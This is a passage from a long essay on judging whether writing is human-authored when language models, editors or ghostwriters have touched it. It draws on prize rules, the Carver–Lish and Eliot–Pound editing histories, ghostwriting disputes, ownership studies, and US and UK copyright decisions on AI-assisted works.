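| Nebula Awards, amended text | Disqualified if a language model made it | Disqualified if a language model suggested it | Disqualified |
| SFWA committee's categories | Accepted | Disqualified if the AI's word is in the final text | Disqualified |
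| Authors Guild mark | Accepted | Accepted in trifling amounts | Not accepted |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No mark needed | Probably no mark needed | Unclear if the meaning is unchanged |
| Kindle Direct Publishing, 2023 | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| SCBWI | Forbidden if generative AI made it | Forbidden if generative AI suggested it | Forbidden |

Nearly all of these rules depend on what authors report about themselves. The Guild verifies authors' identities but not their books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It replies to critics that publishers also rely on authors' promises, and that anyone who breaks the promise can be liable for damages. SCBWI goes further and may ask finalists for drafts or revision histories. These could distinguish a comma fix from a rewritten paragraph, if the writer kept the earlier version.

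### Lenient rules and strict ones

The best argument for leniency is that a ban on any use of a language model at any point falls hardest on writers who struggle most with standard written English. A dyslexic writer or a second-language writer like Elena may have chosen every word of a story and still need hundreds of corrections. If she can afford a copy editor who doesn't use a language model, the editor can fix her tenses without breaking the Nebula rule. If she can afford only a grammar checker, the same corrections may disqualify her.

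SFWA has acknowledged part of this problem. Its committee accepts speech-to-text, which many disabled writers depend on, as long as a human creates the words. It also warns that non-native speakers' writing can raise suspicion for the wrong reasons. After fraudulent AI submissions got past several magazines, including SFWA's own, the organization's president asked how the field could stay open to new writers around the world when checking them had become harder. SFWA's *Our Heads Are Better Than AI* (2026) rejects blacklisting writers by region.

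But the argument mostly supports correction rather than rewriting, and the causal rule can already accept most corrections without making an exception for anyone. Underwood's open letter illustrates the difference. She disclosed that she had dictated it, had generative AI clean up the "grammar and structure", and then revised it by hand several times until it fully matched her vision. She did this to show AI at work as a business tool, and said that the letter was not a work of art.

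Wendig complained that he couldn't tell how much of the letter he was answering came from a human. He had a point, because "structure" could mean anything from new paragraph breaks to new sentences. Underwood clearly endorsed every word, but only her original dictation would show which words she had chosen. A prize might admit stories written this way out of fairness, but it should then tell entrants and readers that its test is whether the author approved the words.

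The argument for a strict rule is that people can follow a rule only if someone can state it. Entrants have to guess what "trifling" and "standard editing" allow, and the least scrupulous will assume they allow more. "No language models at any point" is much shorter but in practice no clearer, because a writer who doesn't know what runs inside her word processor can't tell whether she has obeyed it.

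A jury could adopt a strict rule that no word may come from a program, except to correct the spelling or grammatical form of a word the entrant wrote. Entrants can apply this rule to each suggestion as it appears, whatever tool produced it. Elena could accept "came" but not "finally". To be fair to second-language writers, the jury should also allow small words that the grammar requires, even though a program will occasionally supply "the" where the writer might have wanted "a".

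Such a rule would still exclude a few words that writers choose with great care. An essay in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, raises the case of a writer whose autocomplete garbles what she is typing. She laughs and keeps the result because she prefers it to her own word. She chose that word more deliberately than most of the others in her story, but the program was the first to put it there.

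## Judging text changed by an editor or written by a ghostwriter

The causal rule requires only that a person caused each word choice. Omar met that requirement when he replaced "changed" with "revised" in Clara's notice, even though a grammar tool could have made the same edit. By this rule, a memoir written entirely by a ghostwriter is as human-written as Adam's letter. This won't satisfy some people who ask whether a text is human-written, because they also want to know whether the person named on the cover wrote it.

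The rule therefore needs two versions:

- The any-person version: some person caused each word.
- The named-author version: the named author caused each word.

A text that passes the named-author version also passes the any-person version, but the ghostwritten memoir passes only the any-person version. Clara's notice would also pass only that version if Omar had been her only helper, because of the single word "revised". Approving a word doesn't count as causing it in either version.

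The any-person version is enough for a corpus builder but not for the judge who receives a letter of remorse. If Ben had paid his cousin to write the letter, the judge would have learned as little about Ben's own words as she did from the chatbot's letter. A strict named-author version is too narrow for a prize jury, because it would exclude any novel in which an editor had replaced one word.

### What Gordon Lish did to Raymond Carver's stories

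In 1981 the American writer Raymond Carver published *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love*, a collection of 17 very spare stories. The book made him famous, and other writers imitated its style for decades. Much of that style came from his editor, Gordon Lish, who later sold his papers to a library at Indiana University. *The Carver Chronicles* (Max, 1998) describes pages in those papers full of Lish's handwritten strikeouts, additions and comments.

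Lish removed about half of the book. According to a *New Yorker* essay quoted in North Coast Journal (2007), he cut the manuscript by 40% and later sent Carver a second, further edited version. The Millions' *It's All Right to Cry* (2010) puts the total at about 55%. If both figures are right, the second round removed a quarter of what the first had left. Giles Harvey writes in The New York Review of Books that three stories lost at least 70% of their length, ten got new titles and Lish rewrote 14 endings. Enrico Monti, who studied the manuscripts for The Raymond Carver Review (2007), counts at least nine rewritten or reshaped endings. The counts probably differ because deciding when a shortened ending becomes a new one takes judgement.

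In one story, the narrator remembers a drowned man's arm coming out of a lake. Carver wrote that "it seemed to herald the misfortune that dogged our family in the coming years". In Lish's version, "it was like so long to good times and hello to bad". The sentences make much the same point in almost entirely different words. Lish's counts as human-written under the any-person version of the rule, but Carver didn't cause its wording.

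But most of Lish's editing was deletion, and the causal rule doesn't cover words missing from the text. The same gap appeared when a predictive keyboard's suggestion led somebody to leave out "green". If an editor cuts a story from 1,000 words to 450 and adds nothing, she has removed 55% of it, but the writer still caused every word that remains. The large percentages for Carver's book therefore don't show how many of its words were Lish's.

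Deletion can still change a story's effect. Max gives the example of an earlier story in which Lish cut everything after a remark about dogs you "couldn't do anything with", making Carver's words the ending. Similarly, the last story in the 1981 book originally ended with a husband telling his wife and daughter that he loved them as he left home. In Lish's version, the husband announces that he has one more thing to say, "But then he could not think what it could possibly be."

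Lish also made hundreds of smaller choices that helped create what readers took for Carver's voice. According to Monti, he replaced "drinking" with "booze" and "people" with "folks", broke long paragraphs into short ones, and added many instances of "he said" and "she said". Biblioklept's *You have to have an interest in the world* reproduces the opening of the title story, in which Lish renamed a character from Herb to Mel. A single renaming changes a word everywhere the name appears, so a count of changed words can exaggerate how many choices an editor made.

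Readers couldn't tell Carver's words from Lish's. The novelist Geoffrey Wolff, reviewing Carver's first major collection, which Lish had also edited, wrote that he would like to think he could identify Carver "on the evidence of a paragraph". Max had particularly loved a description of a waitress's thighs in one of the early stories, but discovered in the archive that Lish had written it.

#### Whether Carver agreed

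On 8 July 1980, after spending the night reading Lish's version, Carver wrote to Lish and begged him to stop the book. He was afraid for his health and his recovery from alcoholism, and he didn't know what to tell friends who had read the original stories. Lish told Max that he remembered a letter and "just went ahead". Less than a week after sending his plea, Carver wrote again that he was "thrilled about the book".

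Carver's widow, the poet Tess Gallagher, takes the first letter as proof that he did not ultimately accept the changes. Harvey replies that Carver did change his mind. When Carver chose stories for a 1988 selection, he kept Lish's versions of eight stories from the 1981 book and restored only three to his own. *My Words, Your Words*, in the Dublin Review of Books, also argues that Lish was not simply a bully, since Carver had sought his help for years and thought it improved much of his work.

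This dispute is relevant to whether Lish treated Carver fairly, but it can't settle who caused the words. If Carver's approval were enough to make the words his, they would have been Lish's on 8 July and Carver's a week later, even though nobody had changed a line in between.

### What Ezra Pound did to The Waste Land

T. S. Eliot was much more open about his debt to an editor. He dedicated *The Waste Land* (1922) to the poet Ezra Pound as "il miglior fabbro", a phrase from Dante meaning "the better craftsman". Eliot's widow, Valerie, published the drafts in facsimile in 1971, so anybody can see what Pound changed.

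Pound mainly cut. He struck out some 70 lines of rhyming couplets in the manner of Alexander Pope that had opened the third part, and he cut the fourth part from more than 90 lines to ten. Discouraged, Eliot asked whether to drop those ten as well, and Pound insisted that he keep them. Pound also supplied a few words. Eliot had written that Lil's husband was coming back out of the Transport Corps, and Pound suggested the soldiers' slang "demobbed", which is in the finished poem.

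Eliot's first wife, Vivien, also wrote comments on the draft, and the line "What you get married for if you don't want children?" is hers. Either "demobbed" or Vivien's line is enough to make *The Waste Land* fail the named-author version, but the poem passes the any-person version.

### Why readers still call these works Carver's and Eliot's

One possible explanation is that readers don't care who chose the words. Harvey expects them to treat Lish's editing of Carver as a footnote, as they do Pound's editing, and cites Pound's remark about great poems that "it makes not a jot of difference who writes them". The novelist Don DeLillo made a similar prediction but gave readers a less noble motive. He warned Lish that if people learned how much of Carver's best work was due to an editor, they would forget it at once, because it was "too complicated" and would spoil their reading.

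DeLillo may be right about how readers behave, but his prediction doesn't give them a good reason to credit Carver. A better reason is that people usually credit a writer for the work as a whole. Carver invented the characters and what happens to them and wrote a complete version of each story, and all of Lish's changes were responses to that text. Eliot did the same for his poem. Amazon follows a similar habit with its "AI-assisted" label.

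This reason gets weaker as the editing gets heavier. In "Tell the Women We're Going", Carver built slowly towards a murder over a long afternoon. Lish cut 40% of the story, removed the pursuit that leads up to the killing and wrote a new ending. Max thinks this was closer to a wholesale rewrite. Lish told friends he had changed some stories so much that they were more his than Carver's, though he had an interest in saying so.

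A prize jury that wants to admit edited books should openly relax the named-author version, since editors choose some of the words. It could require the entrant to have written a complete draft and chosen nearly all of the final wording. *The Waste Land* would easily meet that requirement, but some of Carver's stories might fail it, which seems right for a prize that rewards prose style.

### Ghostwriters

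In 1982 Carver asked Lish to help with his next book "as a good editor" and "not as my ghost". A ghostwriter's client may not even have written a first draft.

The cover of *The Art of the Deal* (1987) credits Donald Trump "with Tony Schwartz", a journalist. In 2016 Schwartz told Jane Mayer of *The New Yorker* that he had written the book. He said that Trump lost patience with interviews, so Schwartz spent months listening in on Trump's phone calls instead. He also said that Trump changed almost nothing in the manuscript except to remove criticism of a few powerful people. Trump told Mayer, "I wrote the book." Howard Kaminsky, who had run the publishing house, said that Trump "didn't write a postcard for us".

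The book's phrase "truthful hyperbole" illustrates the usual division of labour. Schwartz says he invented it to describe Trump's way of exaggerating, and that Trump loved it. If so, the phrase expresses Trump's outlook and had his approval, but Schwartz came up with it, so it passes the any-person version of the rule and fails the named-author version.

*Profiles in Courage* (1956), which won then-senator John F. Kennedy a Pulitzer Prize, is a more mixed case. In December 1957 the columnist Drew Pearson said on television that somebody else had written it for Kennedy. Kennedy hired a lawyer and showed the broadcaster his handwritten notes, and his aide Theodore Sorensen denied under oath that he had written the book. The broadcaster retracted the claim.

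Half a century later, in his memoir *Counselor* (2008), Sorensen wrote that he had produced a first draft of most chapters and had "helped choose the words of many of its sentences". He said Kennedy had worked particularly hard on the first and last chapters. The historian Herbert Parmet had examined the surviving drafts and concluded in 1980 that most of the literary work was Sorensen's.

Sorensen's two statements needn't contradict each other if "author" in the first meant the person who decided what the book would argue and took responsibility for it. That is a common meaning of the word, but the named-author version is about who chose the words, and by Sorensen's own account many of the book's sentences don't meet it.

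### Uttering, composing and standing behind words

In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles, which helps keep these meanings apart. The animator utters the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. Calling Goffman's "author" the composer avoids confusion with the named author.

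| Text | Animator | Composer | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's letter | Adam | Adam | Adam |
| A statement that a speechwriter drafts for a minister and a spokesman reads out | The spokesman | The speechwriter | The minister |
| *The Art of the Deal*, as Schwartz describes it | The publisher, by printing it | Schwartz | Trump |
| Ben's letter | Ben, by copying it out | The chatbot | Ben |

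Goffman was describing talk, and the animator's role matters less in print. The other two roles explain much of the disagreement over ghostwriting. When Trump says "I wrote the book" and Schwartz says the same, Trump can at least claim to be the principal, while Schwartz claims to be the composer, which is the only role the causal rule concerns.

A principal ought to take responsibility for errors in the text. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* reports that Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained quotations that chatbots had invented or that appeared to be made up. Rosenbaum said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in his research, writing and editing, and took "full responsibility" for the errors. Taking responsibility doesn't show which sentences he composed.

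Goffman's composer selects both the sentiments and the words, but those can come from different sources too. If a politician tells his ghostwriter exactly what he thinks about a war and leaves the wording to her, he chooses the sentiments, as Ben chose remorse, and she chooses the words.

### Giving a person and a program the same brief

Suppose Frank, a retired politician, records six hours of memories and writes ten pages of notes. He gives the same material to a ghostwriter and to a language model. Each returns a chapter about his first election. He reads both chapters, likes them and changes nothing.

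Frank did the same things in both cases. Like Ben's prompt, his material explains what each chapter is about but not why it says "soaked" rather than "drenched". Any phrase he spoke on the recordings that the writer or the model kept for the same point in the story is his in either chapter. Both chapters fail the named-author version to the same extent.

Frank hired the ghostwriter, so he supplied her motive for writing. The legal doctrine that a responsible person's free choices can separate an earlier person from the result therefore doesn't apply. If it did, Frank would be less of a cause of the ghostwriter's chapter than of the model's, because a program's output wouldn't separate him from the words in the same way. That would be an odd reason to say the ghostwritten chapter is more truly his.

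The any-person version separates the two chapters only because a person wrote one and a model wrote the other. A corpus builder has good reason to care about that difference, since only the ghostwriter's chapter contains a person's word choices. A reader who bought the memoir to hear Frank's own voice has much less reason to care, because Frank wrote neither chapter. If she accepts the ghostwriter but objects to the model, she must have some other objection. She may think that a person who listened to Frank for six hours understood what he meant, or that ghostwriters deserve the work.

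Real ghostwriters often do more than Frank's did. They ask awkward questions, and the answers change the book. That gives the client more chances to suggest words himself. A language model can interview a client too, so this difference depends on how the ghostwriter works, not on whether it is a person or a program.

#### An experiment with a fictional ghostwriter

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, came close to testing Frank's situation. In December 2022 they gave 96 people two ready-made postcard texts from New York to publish online. They said an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other. Sasha didn't exist, and both texts came from the same set of 15 that GPT-3 had generated. The participants had no influence over the wording of either text.

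Participants had to pick the author or authors from a menu that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha". Of the 96, 79 credited the ghostwriter when they thought it was a human, and 71 did when they thought it was an AI. One participant explained that a person "is not [a] tool", whereas an AI system is. People also felt that the text belonged to them slightly more when they thought an AI had written it, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

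The evidence for the difference in credit is weaker than it looks. Draxler and colleagues report a test statistic of 31.9, but on the kind of paired test they describe, a gap of eight people can't produce a value above 8. However, *AnchoredAI* (Singh et al., 2025) cites a supporting study in which people consistently gave AI less credit than human collaborators for what it contributed to a text.

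The experiment followed one from July 2022 that gave the effect its name. Thirty people each produced four postcards. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in a GPT-3 draft for another, chose the third from three GPT-3 drafts, and were given the fourth already written. They said that all three machine-written cards belonged more to the AI than to themselves. But when they posted the cards and filled in an open "author" field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any of them. Draxler and colleagues use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for this tendency to sign AI-written text without feeling that it is one's own.

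The share who credited the AI was therefore at most 23% with an empty field and 74% with a menu. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the menu may not explain the whole gap. Prize organizers who want honest answers should probably still list "ghostwriter" and "AI" as options on the entry form instead of leaving a blank line for the author's name. But the postcards described trips that nobody had taken, and the participants had nothing to lose by being honest. An entrant with prize money at stake might behave differently.

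### Feeling that a text is one's own

Researchers have since studied what makes people feel that a text they wrote with AI belongs to them, a feeling they call psychological ownership. If this feeling closely matched the causal rule, a jury could learn a lot by asking entrants whether their words felt like their own.

The feeling of ownership does sometimes follow the rule. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes research by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. This agrees with the rule because a longer prompt usually determines more of the wording. The same paper cites a finding that people feel more ownership when they work an AI's suggestions into their text by hand than when the software inserts them. That fits the rule only if they change the wording in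 the process. Copying out his letter by hand didn't make Ben the source of any of its words.

The feeling of ownership and the rule can also move in opposite directions. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without help, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some of that difference may come from the type of document rather than the AI help, since nobody wrote a proposal or cover letter unaided.

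The researchers also randomly chose half of the participants to receive suggestions in their own style, which the program imitated from a sample of their writing. These participants felt 0.43 points more ownership of their text than the others did, even though they had caused fewer of its words. The share they took from the program was about five percentage points higher.

An entrant can therefore sincerely say that a story feels like hers even when a program chose much of its wording, especially if the program has learned to imitate her style. Skilled human ghostwriters also imitate their clients' styles.

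In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) took this imitation much further. Weinberg has a speech impairment and types what he wants to say. He saved seven months of his messages, fine-tuned a language model on them, and used its suggestions in conversation for three months. The model reproduced his multicultural way of talking well, but its suggestions sometimes included private details at the wrong moment.

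Under the causal rule, such a model's words don't count as Weinberg's just because it learned them from him. If he had already settled on a reply and the model offered it, the words are his, as "will" was Clara's. If the model offered a joke that he had made in March and hadn't thought of since, the model selected it this time. He might reasonably prefer a different standard for speech that he needs to take part in a conversation at all.

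### An editor who secretly uses a language model

Both versions of the rule become harder to apply when an editor or ghostwriter passes the work on. If Frank's ghostwriter gives his notes to a chatbot and delivers the result as her own, his chapter no longer counts as human-written under the any-person version, even though Frank's own part hasn't changed and he may never find out.

The novelist Mia Ballard says something like this happened to her. She self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Meanwhile, readers had begun saying online that the prose looked machine-made. According to Rowe's *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves*, Max Spero, the founder of the detection company Pangram, said the full text appeared to be 78% AI-generated.

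In March 2026 *The New York Times* approached Hachette with what it described as evidence of AI use in the horror novel *Shy Girl*. The next day Hachette cancelled the American edition and said it would withdraw the British one, which had sold fewer than 1,900 print copies. It said it remained "committed to protecting original creative expression and storytelling". LiFO's *Το μυθιστόρημα τρόμου «Shy Girl» αποσύρθηκε λόγω υποψιών για χρήση τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the newspaper's report, adds that Hachette's imprint Orbit decided this after a long and thorough review of the text.

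Ballard denied using AI to write the book. She told the newspaper that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used AI, without her knowledge, according to The Washington Times (2026). She said she couldn't explain how the editing had worked because she was taking legal action, and that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do".

News reports differ on how much Hachette found out. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that the publisher concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) mentions only "strong suspicions", and the statement Rowe quotes contains no finding about who or what wrote the text. Hachette did withdraw the novel, but the claim that a program wrote much of it is an allegation,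 as is Ballard's claim about her acquaintance. Spero's percentage is a detector's estimate, and detectors sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated.

If Ballard's account is true, the words the acquaintance's program chose fail both versions of the rule, but she didn't deceive anyone about them. If the accusation against her is true, those words fail in the same way. Both accounts could lead to the same published novel, so reading *Shy Girl* more closely can't show which is true. The manuscript she sent to the acquaintance would be far more useful. If the suspicious passages were already in it, the editing can't explain them. If they first appeared in the version the acquaintance returned, her account becomes much more plausible, although the comparison wouldn't show whether the acquaintance or a program had composed them.

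Hachette requires authors to submit original work and asks them to disclose any use of AI. An author in the position Ballard describes could answer honestly and still be wrong. Publishers and prize juries could reduce this risk by asking everyone who worked on the text for the same disclosure, and authors could ask their editors to mark every change. An editor's disclosure could still be false if she lied or didn't know that her grammar tool uses a language model.

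## Deciding when a contribution amounts to authorship

Omar chose the word "revised" in Clara's notice, but few people would call him one of its authors. Causing some of a text's words is not enough to make someone its author, and a copyright examiner or a prize jury has to decide what else is required.

Balganesh proposes that courts decide who counts as an author in two steps. First, a court uses the but-for and NESS tests to find the people who had a part in causing the work, which he calls creation in fact. Then it asks whether treating each of them as an author would serve the purposes of copyright, which he calls legal creation. The second step can only remove people from the list, so someone who had no part in causing the work can't become an author.

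Negligence law works in a similar way. Suppose a company carelessly makes a faulty computer, and a customer is injured in a car accident while taking it to be repaired. She wouldn't have made the trip if the computer had worked, so the company is a cause of her injuries. A court would still probably not hold the company liable, because making computer companies pay for road accidents would do little to encourage careful manufacturing or to put blame where it belongs.

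Balganesh's two steps are a 2017 proposal about American copyright, not the law. He argues that courts already make such judgements but hide them inside other doctrines, such as the requirement that a work be original.

### Reasons to deny that a cause is an author

Balganesh would deny authorship to someone who had too little control over the process, especially while the expression was taking shape. David Slater set up the camera for the monkey selfie but didn't direct the monkey when it took the picture. If he had trained and directed it, he might have been the author. An artist who slips and spills paint on a canvas also lacks control, because the pattern is accidental. So does a customer who commissions a work from an independent contractor, because the contractor makes the choices.

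A person does not need complete control over a work to be its author. A painter who mixes two shades and gets an unplanned effect of light is still the author of the portrait, so courts would have to weigh control against chance in each case. Balganesh requires control because copyright exists partly to encourage people to create things, and someone who had hardly any control over the result was probably not responding to that encouragement.

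This reasoning works for spilled paint, but less well for someone who prompts a program hundreds of times, perhaps because he hopes to own the result. Balganesh also says that people who lack control can't reproduce the outcome, but reproducibility is a poor test of control over software. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), some AI systems let users fix a "seed", a number that starts the generating process, and then return nearly the same output whenever the user repeats the prompt. With a fixed seed, Ben might be able to reproduce his letter whenever he liked, but he would still have had no say in whether it contained "sorry" or "ashamed".

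A court can also exclude a cause as disproportionate, by comparing the quality, amount or monetary value of someone's contribution with what they would gain as an author, such as income, credit or a share of ownership. American law treats joint authors as equal owners even when their work was unequal, which makes courts reluctant to recognise minor contributors as authors. A film's director can therefore be its author when a camera operator or a script consultant is not. Balganesh bases this reason for exclusion on what people deserve.

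He would also exclude a person whose claim would conflate her creative choices with somebody else's. Suppose a novelist's book becomes a film, another writer bases a children's story on the film, and a translator puts that story into French. None of the later works would exist without the novel, so the novelist is a cause of the French text. But calling her its author would obscure the choices that the filmmaker, the children's writer and the translator made. She may still own any parts of her novel that survive in their works.

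Balganesh calls this ground "personality conflation", after the idea that authors put their personality into a work through their individual choices. It applies only when the later works are lawful. If training a chatbot on novels is lawful, the same ground would stop the novelists from counting as authors of Ben's letter, even though the chatbot learned to write partly from them.

### A suggestion, a rewritten paragraph and a ghostwriter

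The causal rule applies to one word at a time, but authorship belongs to a work or a substantial part of one. Clara's keyboard supplied the word "meet", and she had no control over which words it would offer. But she controlled what the notice announced and nearly all of its wording, which is easily enough to make her its author. The suggestion she accepted doesn't undermine her authorship, just as the unplanned effect of light doesn't undermine the painter's.

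The others who might claim a share of the notice contributed too little to justify one. Omar supplied one word in twelve, so giving him half the ownership would be absurd. The keyboard's manufacturer would have an even weaker claim, since nobody there had heard of the committee.

Authorship is harder to decide when a tool rewrites a whole paragraph. Suppose Elena's grammar tool rewrites one as thoroughly as it rewrote her sentence about the ship. She had full control over the draft but very little over the tool's rewording. It is fairest to treat her as the author of what remains from the draft, such as the events, their order and her surviving phrases, but not of the new wording.

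Balganesh intends disproportion mainly for comparing people, and nobody else worked on Elena's paragraph. The idea is still useful to a jury, because credit for inventing the scene would be in proportion to what she did, but a prize for the beauty of her sentences would not.

Frank, the retired politician, fails the control test if his ghostwriter worked independently and chose the wording herself. Sole credit would also be out of proportion to what he contributed. He would pass if he had dictated the chapter and she had only typed it up. She can sign her copyright over to him, but that doesn't change who wrote the chapter.

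### Why the threshold depends on the purpose

Whether a person created a text in fact depends mostly on what happened. Two people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about whether the person created it in the legal sense, because that depends on what we want to use the word "author" for.

Each of Balganesh's grounds serves a different purpose. Control is about encouraging creation, disproportion is about giving people what they deserve, and conflation is about keeping one person's choices distinct from another's. He thinks courts can apply all three without first deciding which purpose matters most. That may be true in easy cases, but a persistent prompter may be encouraged to create and still have chosen none of the expression, so the purposes may conflict.

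Britain's 1988 copyright statute shows how much the purpose can matter. It named the producer as the author of a sound recording, so a court wouldn't have to investigate what each person did in the studio. For a computer-generated work, the author was whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Ben could claim to have done that for his letter by typing one line. Such a rule is reasonable if the purpose is to give every work an identifiable owner, but it would be useless to the judge reading his letter, who wants to know whether the remorse is in his own words.

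### The U.S. Copyright Office's answer

In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office published its view of how much a person must contribute to be the author of something made with AI. It had received more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, and about half dealt with this question. The office concluded that existing law was adequate and that examiners would have to judge each case on its facts.

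It regards using AI to assist a writer as harmless. Whether she counts as the author depends on how she uses a system rather than what kind of system it is. If she asks a chatbot for ideas or an outline and then writes the text herself, she remains the author, because she consults the machine's output without incorporating it.

The office treats prompts very differently. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, and the office concluded that a prompt to current systems conveys only ideas. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and the framing. The program followed some of these instructions and ignored others. It also filled in what the prompt left out, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and it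 gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the office ran the same prompt again, the program produced a very different cat.

The US Copyright Office doesn't think revising a prompt many times makes the user an author, because the user is "re-rolling" the dice and choosing among the results, and American copyright doesn't reward effort by itself. The office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the theory that someone becomes an author by deciding that an output is what they wanted. The law professor Daniel Gervais had objected to this theory by pointing out that a man who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset may find one that fits his idea perfectly, but he still didn't paint it.

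This agrees with the earlier conclusion that approving a word is different from causing it, but not everyone accepts it. One group that commented compared repeated prompting to the way a painter keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches her vision. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person should count as the author if her instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her own original conception.

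The office replied that even Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land, chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his body. A painter dabbing at a canvas also starts from the marks already there, while a user who runs a prompt again may get an entirely new picture.

This reply is stronger for pictures than for text, because a written description can't fix every detail of an image, while a prompt for a letter can contain the letter's exact words. Ben could also tell the chatbot to change "sorry" to "ashamed" and leave everything else alone. If it did, "ashamed" would be his word, just as if he had typed it into the letter. The office allows that systems may one day give users so much control that the machine's part becomes mechanical, but a chatbot that follows instructions can already give a user that much control over a single word.

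#### Human expression that survives in the output

A person can also give a program her own work along with a description of what she wants. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a hand-drawn illustration into an AI system with a prompt asking for a realistic cyborg woman with roses growing from her head. The office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained clearly perceptible, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. It didn't cover the realistic lips and shadows that the program had added.

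The office's report also mentions a writer who uploads a first-person story and has a program change it to the third person. Much of her expression would still be visible in the result, and copyright would protect that part. Elena could claim the same protection for whatever survives of her paragraph.

Perceptible human expression is sometimes hard to separate from the rest of a work. The office's review board upheld a refusal to register an image that a program had made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph. The board found too little human authorship in the result.

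#### Where assisting ends

One objection is that the office's line between assisting a writer and making expressive choices for her is unclear. Clara's grammar tool did both when it replaced "talk about" with "discuss", since choosing better words is one of the most common ways to assist a writer. The office says that uses in which the system makes expressive choices "require further analysis". Clara can learn from this that her case may be difficult, but not how it would be decided.

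In practice the office avoids most of these problems by ignoring trivial amounts of machine-generated material. But neither the office nor the Authors Guild says how many suggested synonyms a novelist can accept before the amount stops being trivial. The office says that few bright-line rules are possible.

This vagueness is easier to defend in copyright than in a prize rule. An examiner can register the novel and exclude the machine's contribution from the claim, so the novelist keeps most of what she wanted, whereas a prize jury has to admit or reject the whole book.

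### Thaler and Allen in the courts

American courts have so far decided only the simplest case. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture of train tracks entering a portal, and named his AI system as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that a copyrightable work must have a human author. One reason was that a machine has no lifespan from which to calculate the copyright term, which is usually the author's life plus 70 years, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in a later case.

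The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026). The ruling against him stands, but it leaves Ben's position open. Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself because he built and used the system, but the D.C. Circuit didn't consider that argument because he hadn't raised it with the Copyright Office. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* points out that nobody has yet ruled on how much human input is enough.

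Jason Allen's case could clarify when a contribution amounts to authorship. Allen made the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a state art competition. He says he entered at least 624 prompts, each returning four images, then chose one image and edited it with other software. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that his edits added something creative, and offered to consider registering them if he gave up his claim to the part Midjourney had generated. Allen refused and sued.

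Allen relies partly on a 1951 decision about engravings copied from old paintings. The judges suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, he can adopt the accidental line as his own. The office answers that the slip is still the engraver's, whereas Allen wants to adopt an image that a program made. By the same distinction, a writer who keeps a word that autocomplete garbled is adopting an accident that the machine partly caused.

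The office also argues that there is no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. He could only accept each image whole or try again. The office acknowledges that newer image generators let people edit a picture by describing the changes, but says Allen's case doesn't concern those tools. Chatbots that revise a draft on request resemble the newer tools more than the one Allen used, so even a clear ruling against him wouldn't settle the case of somebody who spends a week revising a story through prompts.

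Both sides have asked the court to decide the case without a trial. It was still pending in late November 2026, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

### Joint authors who did not write the words down

Courts had to decide what makes someone an author long before AI, because collaborators often dispute who made the result. In a 1991 American case, Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce, a man hired a printer to turn a collection of maps into a new map. The printer adjusted the scales, relettered the street names and added diving sites. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court held that the man was the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and left the printer only "simple transcription".

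By the same reasoning, Jamir Nazir would be the author of a story he dictated to his phone. The person who determines the expression is the author, even if someone or something else writes it down.

Under American law, joint authors must each contribute more than a trivial amount of creative expression and intend to combine their contributions. Someone who only describes what a commissioned work should do or look like doesn't qualify. This rules out Frank if he only said what his memoir should cover, but not if much of his own phrasing from the recordings went into it.

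English law is more generous to people who contribute something other than wording. In Kogan v Martin (2019), the Court of Appeal considered the authorship of the screenplay for the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. Nicholas Martin had written the script, but his former partner, Julia Kogan, said she had helped develop the story and characters. The trial judge had declared Martin the sole author.

The appeal judges ordered a new trial. They said that asking "who did the writing?" is never enough, because one person can create the plot while another writes the words. Joint authors must collaborate on a common design, and each must make a contribution, though not necessarily an equal one, that expresses their own intellectual creation. At the new trial, the court found that Kogan was a joint author and gave her a 20% share.

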